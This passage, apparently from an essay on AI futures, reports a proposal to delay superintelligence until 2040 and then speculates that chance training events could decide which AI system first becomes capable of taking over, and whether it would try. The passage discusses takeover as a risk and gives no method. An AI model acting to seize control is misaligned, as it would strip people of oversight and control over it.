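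People can also choose when to build superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now wants to delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo stresses in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that this plan is a proposal, not a prediction.

The identity of the AI involved probably depends on small events more than anything else about the conflict does. Several developers are close in capability and release new models every few months, so a single failed training run could change which system first becomes capable of taking over. If models' goals depend on accidents in training, that failure could also affect whether the first capable system would try to take over.
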